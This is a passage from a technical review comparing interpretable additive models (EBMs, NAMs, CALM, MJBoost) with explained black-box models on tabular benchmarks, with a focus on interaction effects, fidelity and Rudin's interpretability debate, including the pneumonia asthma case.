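On the bicycle data, keeping only main effects makes the squared error almost seven times as large. Adding pairwise interactions removes about three quarters of the increase on the bicycle data and about half on the loan data. The rest may come from interactions among three or more features, or from imperfect copying of the black-box model.

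On the telescope data, which come from simulations of a gamma-ray detector, adding pairwise interactions changes neither the AUC nor its reported margin of error. This is surprising because a single decision tree does better than the main effects alone, and the network does much better. The repeated figures may be a copying error.

On the pneumonia and credit data, the main effects predict as well as the network, and even a linear model comes close. They may still describe the network poorly, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases by their true outcomes, not how closely its predictions match the network's. The network could contain interactions that change the predictions for many patients without improving the ranking. Someone auditing the network would need to know about these interactions, even though an analyst who only wants good predictions could ignore them.

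A further comparison by Tan and colleagues separates the error caused by using single-feature curves from the error caused by how the curves are made. The sum of each case's own Shapley values predicted bicycle rentals with an error of 0.37, about the same as the network's. Averaging those values into one curve per feature raised the error to 1.02. Distilled curves did only slightly better, at 0.98, so nearly all of this loss comes from using single-feature curves. On the loan data, averaging raised the error from 1.99 to 5.10, but distilled curves had an error of only 2.35, so most of the loss there comes from how the curves were made.

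### What an additive model loses in accuracy

The models that Ferrere and colleagues explained also differ in how well they predict. The EBMs had ten pair terms, and the NAMs had none. The scores are accuracy for classification and R² for regression.

| Dataset | NAM | EBM | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical grid | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Californian house prices | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
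| Diabetes | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Bicycle rentals | not trained | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Census income | not trained | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Superconductors | not trained | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The NAM is clearly behind on the grid and house-price data. The diabetes scores are too uncertain to rank the models, because the test set has only about 154 patients and the standard error of each score is about 0.035.

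A NAM and an EBM differ in more than their pair terms, so this table can't isolate the effect of leaving pairs out. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) provides a better comparison, between EBMs trained with and without pairs on six datasets.

| Dataset (measure) | EBM, main effects only | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices (RMSE) | 0.559 | 0.492 | 0.443 |
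| Release year of songs (mean squared error) | 85.81 | 83.16 | 78.53 |
| Intensive care, MIMIC-II (AUC) | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Intensive care, MIMIC-III (AUC) | 0.809 | 0.821 | 0.819 |
| Census income (AUC) | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Credit (AUC) | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.978 |

On house prices, the EBM without pairwise interactions has a squared error 59% higher than XGBoost's, and adding pairs closes about three fifths of the gap. There is also a clear gap on the song data. On the two intensive-care datasets, pairs raise the AUC by about 0.012, and the EBM with pairs does as well as XGBoost. On MIMIC-II, that gain is about as large as the variation between runs. On census income, there is almost nothing to gain from adding pairs.

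*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* shows the same contrast in a larger comparison of 24 datasets. XGBoost beat an EBM without pairwise interactions on 12 of the 14 regression datasets but only 5 of the 10 classification datasets.

Some favourable results for additive models come from models that include pair terms. In *GAM(e) changer or not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) compared five kinds of additive model with six standard models on 12 datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On the five regression datasets, the EBM was always the best interpretable model, and it was the best model overall on two. But they used default settings, which for an EBM include pair terms. Even with pair terms, its RMSE on bicycle rentals was 0.060, against 0.041 for XGBoost, or about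 twice the squared error. On the classification datasets, the best black box was never more than 0.012 ahead in F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

The largest recent benchmark doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a model to be additive, because it includes no boosted ensemble or unrestricted neural network for comparison. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tuned 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best on the 137 regression datasets. On the 79 classification datasets, the methods' scores overlapped heavily, with EBMs slightly ahead.

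In these studies, main effects fall short mostly where features have a joint meaning. For example, latitude and longitude together give a location, and the hour and type of day identify a commute. Main effects also fall short on simulations of physical systems, such as the grid and telescope data. The loss is small or absent for most of the medical, credit and census data, where the outcome is yes or no.

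One plausible reason is that a yes-or-no outcome carries less information per case than a number does, so even a flexible model may struggle to learn interactions from it. Another is that additive classifiers add contributions to the log-odds, so features that multiply the odds need no interaction term. The type of outcome doesn't fully determine the size of the gap, though, because the telescope data are also a classification task and their gap is large. Sample size matters too. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker where high-order interactions dominate.

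The gap to the best available predictor could be larger than in these figures. Ferrere and colleagues, Zschech and colleagues and the 24-dataset comparison all ran XGBoost without tuning it for each dataset. Tuning might also help additive models, since the NAMs that Zschech and colleagues ran with default settings overfitted badly. None of these studies tested a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that can make predictions on a new table without ordinary training. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses such models differently, to choose the interactions for an additive model.

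### Showing the spread around the average

An analyst who keeps the black box can draw individual conditional expectation lines, one per case, on each main-effect plot. If the model is the product x₁·x₂ and both features take the values −1 and +1, the lines form a cross around a flat average, whereas every line is flat for a feature that the model ignores.

A single number can summarise the spread. Let h be the height of a case's own line after centring, and μ the average height of all the lines at the same value of the feature. The feature's heterogeneity is

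H = √(average of (h − μ)²)

H is 1 for both features in the product and 0 for a feature the model doesn't use. Ranking features by H as well as by their main effects would therefore have flagged the weekday.

These plots don't show which other feature causes the spread. An analyst can colour the lines by a second feature but has to guess which one to try. With thousands of cases the lines merge into a band, which shows the range of possible effects but not the effect for a particular case. Xiong and colleagues add that the band covers only the cases in the sample, so a new case may fall outside it. The lines also use the same made-up combinations of features as partial dependence, so they carry the same risk when features are correlated.

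### Separate curves for separate regions

Another remedy is to divide the cases into regions and use a separate additive model in each. For the product, one split on x₂ is enough, because the model is x₁ in one region and −x₁ in the other.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, tested this as an explanation of black boxes. Their algorithms fit a linear model to the black box's predictions, look for a split that lets two separate linear models fit better, and repeat the search within each part. One of their test functions was

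x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂·x₃

with independent features, uniform between −1 and 1. From the formula, the interaction has 15% of the variance, so a single additive model can reach a fidelity R² of 0.85. With n equal regions, the missing share falls to 0.15/n². That gives an R² of 0.963 for 2 regions and 0.9994 for 16. The measured values on test cases were 0.963 and 0.9993.

Two regions may be enough for a rough description, but a very faithful one needs many, because each region replaces a gradual change with a constant slope. The number of regions can also be unstable. When Herbinger and colleagues lowered the improvement required for a split from 15% to 10%, one algorithm produced about 12 regions instead of about 2, and individual runs ranged from 5 to 16.

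Regions work better when an interaction switches abruptly. In a second test, where four regions could describe the function exactly, two of the four algorithms found four regions in every run at one setting. The other two split on a less suitable feature, which produced many more regions and lower fidelity.

Shared regions have a further cost, because every split divides the curves of all the features. In the bicycle data, a split on working days would give humidity two curves even if its effect were the same on both kinds of day. Each curve would also have fewer cases behind it. The conditionally additive local model (CALM), the model behind the 8 am figures above, instead gives each feature its own regions:

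g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ⁽ʳ⁾(xᵢ)

The region r depends on the other features and can be different for each feature. Training has three steps:

1. Train a black box, by default XGBoost.
2. For each feature with above-average spread, look for splits on other features that reduce its heterogeneity H. Keep the splits that most improve an additive copy of the black box.
3. Fit all the curves to the real outcomes by boosting.

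By default, CALM allows up to two successive splits per feature, so a feature has at most four curves. On the 24 datasets, CALM had about eight more curves than an ordinary additive model, while an EBM with pairs had 14 or 15 surfaces. Where XGBoost outperformed the additive model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. It was less accurate than the EBM with pairs on 8 of the 14 regression datasets and more accurate on one.

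A reader also learns less from a CALM curve than from an ordinary shape function. In the bicycle model, the curve for temperature changes at 6:30 am, because temperature matters during the day but hardly at night. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore also changes the temperature contribution, but the curve for the hour doesn't include that change. The plot marks this point with a dotted line, and the omitted change is between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the case.

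The same interaction can also appear in either feature's plot. A CALM could give the hour two curves, one for each type of day, or give the type of day different values at different hours. The algorithm keeps whichever version improves the copy more. Across five refits on overlapping parts of the data, 71% of the features had the same splits every time. The method also can't find an interaction that the black box missed.

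### Experts that depend on context

The neural additive experts (NAEs) of Xiong and colleagues replace sharp regions with gradual changes. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, and each expert produces a possible contribution from that feature's value alone. A gate then looks at all the features and sets the experts' weights, which add up to 1. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts:

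oᵢ = rᵢ₁·gᵢ₁(xᵢ) + rᵢ₂·gᵢ₂(xᵢ) + …

The prediction is still an intercept plus one contribution per feature. Two experts for x₁, with outputs 2x₁ and −2x₁, are enough to represent the product x₁·x₂. When x₂ is +1, the gate can weight them 75% and 25%, so the contribution is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₁ = x₁. When x₂ is −1, the gate swaps the weights and the contribution is −x₁.

A penalty λ on the differences between a feature's experts controls how far the model can depart from additivity. If the experts are identical, the gate has no effect. Xiong and colleagues measured additivity as the share of a contribution's variance that depends only on the feature's own value, averaged over features. On Californian house prices, they found:

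| λ | Additivity | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

With λ = 1, the model is noticeably more additive than with no penalty and has almost the same error. But making it fully additive raises the squared error by about two thirds. With the recommended λ of 0.1, NAEs came close to XGBoost on house prices (0.451 against 0.443) and song years (78.66 against 78.53).

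The explanation has one plot per feature, with a band from the lowest to the highest expert's value. The contribution for any new case is a weighted average of these values, so it always lies within the band. A band of individual curves doesn't guarantee this. In the house-price model, the band is wide between longitudes −120 and −119, and most cases lie near its lower edge. A separate plot of longitude and latitude shows that the higher values are near the coast.

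The band can be wider than necessary. In the product example, it runs from −2 to +2 at either value of x₁, although the contribution is always −1 or +1. The problem was minor on house prices, where the actual contributions spanned about 95% of the band at λ = 0.1.

With only main effects, the reader can't see why a feature's contribution takes the value it does. At λ = 0.1 on house prices, almost half of the variance in a typical contribution comes from other features, through a gate that the main plots don't show. A CALM labels each curve with the condition that selects it, but an NAE's band has no such labels. The division of an interaction between features is also arbitrary. In the product example, x₁ receives the whole interaction, although assigning it to x₂ would give the same predictions. Because x₂ contributes zero in every case, its plot is a flat line with no band, even though x₂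 determines the sign of every contribution from x₁.

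## When are pairwise interactions not enough?

Pairwise interactions are enough when no interaction involves more than two features, and some real datasets come close to this. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) found that, on bicycle rental data, a joint function of hour and working day plus a function of temperature explains 84% of the variance.

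If the joint effect of two features depends on a third, a GA2M cannot represent the target exactly. At best, it learns the sum of curves and pair surfaces that is closest to the target in squared error. Hegland and Pestov prove in *Additive models in high dimensions* that when the features are independent, this sum is the functional ANOVA decomposition truncated after the pairwise terms. The model's squared error, excluding noise, is then at least the variance of the higher-order interactions.

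### Three features that matter only together

Suppose the target is F = x₁·x₂·x₃, and each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability. Every feature averages zero, so

E[F | x₁] = x₁ · E[x₂] · E[x₃] = 0

E[F | x₁, x₂] = x₁ · x₂ · E[x₃] = 0

Knowing two of the features doesn't help predict F, because the third reverses the sign in half of the cases. All the main effects and pair effects are therefore zero, and the three-way interaction accounts for all the variance. The best GA2M predicts 0 for every case. Hegland and Pestov show more generally that, for a product of n independent features symmetric around zero, the best approximation using terms with up to n − 1 features is zero.

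Pair selection fails for the same reason. FAST scores a pair by the mean residuals in four cells, and here every cell has about as many +1 cases as −1 cases. All the scores are zero apart from sampling noise, so the ranking is random. Including every possible pair would not help either.

Most three-way targets are less extreme. The table gives the shares of variance for three examples with independent features.

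| Target | Main effects | Pairs | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of three features, each 1 half the time | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Product of three features, each +1 half the time | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same product, but x₃ is +1 in 90% of cases | 0% | 64% | 36% |

In the last row, x₃ is nearly constant, so the product is usually just x₁·x₂, which a pair surface can represent.

A model can need fewer interactions when the outcome is yes-or-no. For example, an additive classifier can reproduce the AND function of three features without any interactions. If the features are coded 0 and 1, the score c·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5) is positive only when all three are 1, and a large c makes the predicted probabilities almost exactly 0 or 1.

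By contrast, a GA2M trained on three-feature parity does no better than guessing. The parity label is 1 if an odd number of the features are 1, which is the product of the three features when 0 is recoded as −1. With k for the number of features equal to 1, the score −(k − 0.5)(k − 1.5) needs only pairs and gives the right class for seven of the eight combinations. But training minimises log-loss, and the GA2M with the lowest log-loss predicts 50% for every case. Boosting that starts from this constant cannot improve on it, because the residuals cancel in every cell of every pair table.

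### Exclusive-or and parity in practice

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared six classifiers on 40 datasets, including 16 simulated datasets of about 10,000 cases each. It tuned every model by cross-validation. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is chance) on four of the simulated datasets.

| Structure of the target | Features | EBM | XGBoost | LightGBM |
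|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 10 | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| Three products of two features | 12 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| Two pairs hidden among many features | 100 | 0.956 | 0.881 | 0.870 |
| Parity over two groups of three | 12 | 0.507 | 0.503 | 0.507 |

Krishnamoorthy warns that FAST may overlook pairs whose features have weak main effects, because such pairs leave little residual to explain. This seems backwards, because if two features have no main effects, the first stage of training captures none of their joint effect and all of it remains in the residuals. The EBM's good results on the first three datasets support this.

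The EBM was bound to fail on the parity data, but XGBoost and LightGBM (another library for boosted trees) also failed, even though they can represent interactions of any order. In a parity function, no first split reduces the error, so noise determines the tree's first split, and a second split on another relevant feature still doesn't reduce the error.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that this problem can be severe even for a product of two features hidden among many irrelevant ones. According to its bound, with 100 features and up to about 7 million cases, a single greedy tree has an expected squared error of at least half the target's variance. The bound for ensembles is much weaker and, for noise-free outcomes of ±1, guarantees the same error only up to about 1,300 cases. An EBM avoids the problem for pairs because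 FAST tests all 4,950 directly, which probably explains the EBM's lead on the hidden pairs.

Boosted trees are an unreliable test for higher-order interactions. If an EBM and XGBoost predict equally well, the target may have no such interactions, or both models may have failed to capture them.

### A model with no limit on order

Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, introduced a model called MJBoost that can learn interactions of any order and then measure them. It is a sum of units of the form

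h(x) = g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + φ₃(x₃) + …)

Each φ is a curve for one feature, and g is a further curve applied to their sum. If g is a straight line, the unit is additive. If g bends, it joins all the unit's features. For positive features, a single unit with logarithms inside and an exponential outside gives x₁·x₂·x₃. Features that take both signs need more units. The product of two, for example, needs two units:

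x₁·x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Each round of boosting fits one unit to the residuals. The algorithm alternates between fitting g and fitting the inner curves, holding the other fixed each time, then multiplies the unit's output by 0.3 and adds it to the model.

After training, MJBoost splits each prediction into main effects, pair effects and a higher-order remainder, which add up to the prediction. It uses Hoeffding's formulas and averages over the other features as if all features were independent. For most black boxes, this requires averaging over many features at once. But in an MJBoost unit, the other features matter only through the sum of their inner curves, so the algorithm needs only the distribution of that sum.

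Cheon and colleagues tested the model on simulated targets that joined the first k of eight features, with 3,000 training cases. The errors in the table are in standard deviations of the target, so a constant prediction has an error of about 1. The "truncated" results use only MJBoost's main and pair effects.

| Target | True shares (main, pairs, higher) | MJBoost | MJBoost, truncated | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
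| Exponential, k = 2 | 79%, 21%, 0% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Exponential, k = 3 | 69%, 27%, 3% | 0.017 | 0.185 | 0.206 |
| Exponential, k = 6 | 59%, 31%, 10% | 0.053 | 0.327 | 0.372 |
| Sine, k = 3 | 2%, 10%, 88% | 0.085 | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Product, k = 3 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.138 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Product, k = 6 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.823 | 1.017 | 1.004 |

For the exponential target with k = 3, the three-way interaction accounts for about 3.5% of the variance, according to the formula. A model limited to pairwise interactions therefore cannot have an error much below √0.035 ≈ 0.187. The truncated model and the EBM are both close to this limit, so better tuning or pair selection could hardly improve the EBM. The full model's error is one-twelfth of the EBM's.

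MJBoost learned the product of three features fairly well, but its error rose quickly for products of more features. This is probably because it starts its search for a new unit partly from the directions in which the residuals curve most. For a pure product of three or more symmetric features, those directions contain no signal, so the search depends on chance.

### Results on real data

MJBoost had significantly lower error than the EBM on 21 of 35 regression tasks and significantly higher error on 2. Its error was 29% lower by geometric mean, but a few very large gains dominate that average, since the median reduction was only 6%. Tuned LightGBM had the best average rank of the three models.

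Not all of MJBoost's improvement over the EBM comes from higher-order interactions. Cheon and colleagues ran the EBM with default settings but used cross-validation to choose among 16 configurations of MJBoost. The models also differ in how they treat smooth relationships and categories with many levels. On the first split of the data, the truncated MJBoost had a lower error than the EBM on 16 tasks, although both contain only main effects and pairwise interactions.

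A better estimate comes from a version of MJBoost whose units could use at most two features each. The researchers trained it on the seven datasets they had used to develop the method. Its error was 65% higher than the full model's for airfoil noise and 32% higher for the energy efficiency of buildings, but at most about 5% higher on the other five.

This advantage did not appear in classification. On 32 binary tasks, MJBoost and the EBM performed about equally, with a median difference in log-loss of 0.1%. MJBoost was significantly better on 3 tasks and worse on 8. Tuned LightGBM had a similar average AUC, so interactions among three or more features seem to add little on most of these tasks.

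Part of the reason may be that additive scores can imitate an AND. In the tic-tac-toe data, a player wins by filling three squares in a line, so each winning line is an AND of three features. The EBM still reached an AUC of 1.0000 and a lower log-loss than MJBoost. In a three-class task, the model predicts which way a balance tips. The answer depends on weight times distance on each side, and taking logarithms turns the comparison of these two products into a sum of four curves. The EBM classified 98.4% of these cases correctly, compared with 88.8% for tuned LightGBM and 99.5% for MJBoost.

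### Why a small share of variance can matter

Main and pair effects reproduced a median of 99.2% of the variance of MJBoost's predictions on the 35 regression tasks. Dropping the rest raised the test error by a median of 4.1%, but made it about 21 times as large on one task.

The damage depends on how accurate the full model was. Let d be the variance of the dropped part and e the full model's squared error, both as shares of the outcome's variance. If the dropped part is real and unrelated to the model's remaining errors, the typical error grows by a factor of

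√(1 + d/e)

In the median case, d = 0.008. If the full model has an R² of 0.90, then e = 0.10 and the error rises by 4%. With an R² of 0.99, the error rises by 34%, and with an R² of 0.9999, it becomes nine times as large.

The 21-fold increase in error occurs when predicting how many frames per second a computer game will reach. The outcome has a standard deviation of 54.6, and the full model's average error is 0.22. The increase raises that error to about 4.5, which means losing 0.7% of the variance. The curves and surfaces are still a good general description of what affects the frame rate, but they would be a poor replacement for the model if someone needed predictions accurate to within one frame per second.

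House prices in King County, around Seattle, are closer to the typical case. Main and pair effects reproduced 99.4% of the variance. The error was $100,200 for the full model, $104,100 after truncation, $105,300 for the EBM and $125,100 for main effects alone. An analyst could read almost the whole model as plots and lose little accuracy.

### Truncating a model and training a smaller one

The airfoil data contain 1,503 measurements of the noise from a wing section, with five features, including frequency, angle of attack and boundary-layer thickness. On the first split, the full MJBoost model had an error of 1.10 decibels, the truncated model 3.41 and the EBM 1.55.

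Cheon and colleagues conclude that the higher-order part determines the accuracy on this task. That is true of their fitted model, but stopping at pairs does not make the 3.41 decibels unavoidable. The EBM and the MJBoost version with two features per unit both learned pairs directly, and both did much better than the truncated model. Over the same five splits, the average error was about 2.16 decibels for that MJBoost version, 1.93 for the EBM and 1.31 for the full model.

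The cause is probably the averaging over independent features. For example, let F = x₁·x₂·x₃ again, with each feature −1 or +1 equally often, but suppose x₂ and x₃ agree in 90% of cases. Their product is then usually +1, so F usually equals x₁. A GA2M trained on these data learns 0.8·x₁ and explains 64% of the variance. If the decomposition treats the features as independent, every main and pair effect is still zero, so truncating it leaves a constant. The squared error of that constant is 2.8 times that of the trained model.

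Hegland and Pestov prove a limit on this loss. Dependence between features makes some combinations of values more common than they would be under independence, and others rarer. The squared error of the truncated function is at most the lowest possible squared error multiplied by the largest factor of increase and the largest factor of decrease. In the example, these factors are 1.8 and 5, so the squared error after truncation could be at most 9 times the lowest possible. When features are strongly dependent, the limit is too loose to rule out a large loss.

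*The SKIM-FA Kernel* (2021) proves that a function's decomposition assuming independent features can differ by any amount from its decomposition under their real distribution. For example, if the function is c·x₁·x₂ and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the intercept is 0 assuming independence but 0.9c under the real distribution, so the difference grows with the size of c.

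The airfoil features are dependent. Cheon and colleagues report that the parts of the decomposition vary together on the test cases, which would not happen with independent features. Like partial dependence, the averaging also relies on predictions for made-up combinations of feature values, such as a thin boundary layer at an angle where the layer is always thick.

This explanation fits the evidence, but Cheon and colleagues did not test it directly. One test would be to train a GA2M to copy MJBoost's predictions on the real cases. If the copy's error were close to the EBM's, the averaging would be the cause. If it stayed near 3.4 decibels, the cause would have to be something else, such as a difference in what the two models learned.

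Truncation also did worse than an EBM on three of the four tasks where Cheon and colleagues found the largest losses. The table gives each error as a multiple of the full model's error. The figures for these four tasks are approximate because the truncation results come from the first split, while the EBM results are averages over ten splits. For the airfoil data, both results come from the first split.

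| Task | MJBoost, truncated | EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second in games | 21 | 7.0 |
| Time to convert videos | 13 | 6.1 |
| Auction verification | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Airfoil noise | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Ship propulsion | 3.5 | 17 |

Ship propulsion is the exception. The truncated model is about five times as accurate as the EBM there, so the limit on interaction order does not explain most of the EBM's disadvantage. The EBM's step functions may fit a very smooth relationship poorly.

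A truncated black box is therefore a biased way to judge additive models, because the closest possible sum of curves and pair surfaces always approximates the original function at least as well, and can do much better when features are dependent. An analyst should train a GA2M on the outcomes to measure how much accuracy is lost by stopping at pairs. If the aim is to learn how well pairs can describe a particular black box, the analyst should fit them to its predictions on real cases, as the estimator of Ferrere and colleagues does.

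### The number of possible terms

A model with n features has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triples. The numbers grow quickly with the order:

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Four-way terms | Five-way terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 27,405 | 142,506 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 | 75,287,520 |

If interactions of every order are allowed, the number of possible terms grows to more than a billion with 30 features. Zhang and colleagues cite this growth as a reason additive models usually stop at pairs.

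Higher-order terms are also harder to estimate. With 20 bins per feature, a pair table has 400 cells, a three-way table has 8,000 and a four-way table has 160,000. If 10,000 cases were spread evenly, each cell would hold 25 cases in the pair table, about one in the three-way table and almost none in the four-way table. MJBoost avoids these tables because its units consist only of curves, but for the same reason it gives the size of the higher-order remainder without plotting it.

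Enouen and Liu instead search for a small number of useful terms. They train an ordinary neural network, measure the interactions in it, and consider a larger combination only if enough of its smaller subsets interact strongly. This search can find the three-feature product x₁·x₂·x₃ if the network has learned it, even though the product's pair effects are all zero, because they measure interaction strength by squaring the joint effect before averaging it. The joint effect of x₁ and x₂, for example, is x₃, which averages zero, but its square has a positive average.

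They then trained additive networks with terms up to a chosen order. The table shows the mean squared error on test cases for five datasets.

| Dataset | Main effects | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to five-way | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| Californian house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
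| Release year of songs | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Energy use of appliances | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |

Adding triples lowers the error by at most 8%, and for appliances the error rises with each step from main effects to pairs to triples, presumably because of overfitting. The song data are the only dataset here on which the unrestricted network beats all the additive models. The benefit of triples also depends on the learner. When Enouen and Liu added triples to NODE-GAM, whose soft trees can follow sharp changes, the squared error on house prices fell by 21%, from 0.222 to 0.175.

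*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* uses a pretrained tabular model to identify terms with up to three features, then includes them in an EBM. On small datasets with fewer than ten features, these terms produced better average ranks than FAST's pairs, especially when the EBM was limited to a few of them. The ranks don't show how large the improvements were, or how much came from using triples rather than choosing better pairs.

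In both studies, the researchers single out a triple that contains latitude and longitude. Enouen and Liu found that the effect of a district's population on house prices varies with its location, and the other study found that sporty and ordinary versions of a used Fiat 500 have different geographical price patterns. Latitude and longitude are both needed to describe location, so an interaction between location and anything else involves at least three features. A pair term can represent the same kind of interaction if a single categorical feature gives the location, as zip code does in the King County data.

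## Is an additive model easier to understand and check than an explained black box?

An additive model predicts using its curves and pair surfaces, so someone who checks all of them has checked the whole model. Curves recovered from a black box only summarize it, and whatever they omit still affects its predictions. Researchers disagree about whether this difference justifies giving up a more accurate black box.

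### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with its black box 90% of the time, and so is wrong in one case out of ten. If we can't tell which cases those are, we can't trust the explanation, and Rudin argues that we then can't trust the black box either. She therefore recommends training an interpretable model from the start for high-stakes decisions.

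An additive copy of the black box removes some of this uncertainty, because we can run both models on the case in question and see whether their predictions differ. But matching predictions don't show that both models used the same features, as the dispute over COMPAS illustrates. And when we're deciding whether to approve the black box, we can't yet compare the models on future cases.

Some of Rudin's objections are more practical. An analyst with a faulty black box and an imperfect explanation has two models to debug. A judge who can't see how a risk score was calculated can't tell how to combine it with other information. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If people make independent errors in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. But an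 additive model with 130 inputs would have the same problem, so this is an argument for fewer inputs rather than for additivity.

Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

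In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) reply with results from 13 real datasets. They trained four kinds of black box, used several methods to recover curves from each, and added up the curves to make predictions. One of the methods, LIME, fits a simple linear model around each case. The table gives averages over the datasets and black boxes.

| Predictor | AUC on the true outcomes | Fidelity R² to the black box |
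|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 | – |
| Additive spline model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 | – |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.895 | 0.80 |
| Partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.70 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.870 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.845 | 0.54 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, because it remains more accurate than the additive model and its curves convey almost as much about the outcome. They add that the debate also depends on matters these figures don't measure, such as people's ability to contest a decision.

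The fidelity figures weaken their conclusion. The best recovered curves still leave a fifth of the variance in the black box's scores unexplained, and the black box's accuracy advantage probably comes from that remainder. The additive competitor was also a spline model without pairwise interactions, and earlier comparisons suggest that an EBM with them would have narrowed the 0.017 gap.

In medicine, patients could die if an interpretable model is less accurate than a black box. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five understandable measurements and detects 75% of arrests, while the other combines hundreds of variables and detects 85%. The paper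 first answers that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable model. That may be true, but it doesn't help a hospital that has made that investment and still finds a gap. The hospital would also need to know how many false alarms each model raises.

An auditor may be able to query a company's model but not replace it, and an incomplete explanation can still expose a fault. Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. Rudin accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

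Critics also object that some explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models, a point that *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes before answering the critics. An auditor should therefore measure the fidelity of recovered curves before using them. Low fidelity is a clear warning, but other faults are possible even when fidelity is high.

### The asthma pattern

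The asthma problem in the pneumonia data was known long before the additive model that made it famous. Caruana and colleagues recount that researchers in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to decide which pneumonia patients needed hospital care. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers concluded that the networks must have learned this too.

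The researchers knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they chose logistic regression instead because they couldn't tell what else in the networks needed repair. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive care, for example, a network might have recommended treating them at home.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. In the 56-term model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

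The curve for heart rate revealed an oddity in the data. The records gave a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients and contained no values between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered 0 for every normal heart rate.

Curves recovered from the neural networks would probably have revealed their asthma pattern as well, since this only requires querying the networks with the asthma feature switched on and off. The GA2M's advantage is that its list of terms is complete. A neural network might underestimate the risk only for young pregnant women with a fever, and its average curves could hide this. A GA2M can't contain a separate rule for such a combination, so reviewers who have checked all 56 terms don't need to search for one.

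The right correction depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) describes the original pneumonia model as correct for insurers, who want to predict deaths under the usual care. A hospital has to repair it before using it to decide whom to admit.

### Correcting an EBM by hand

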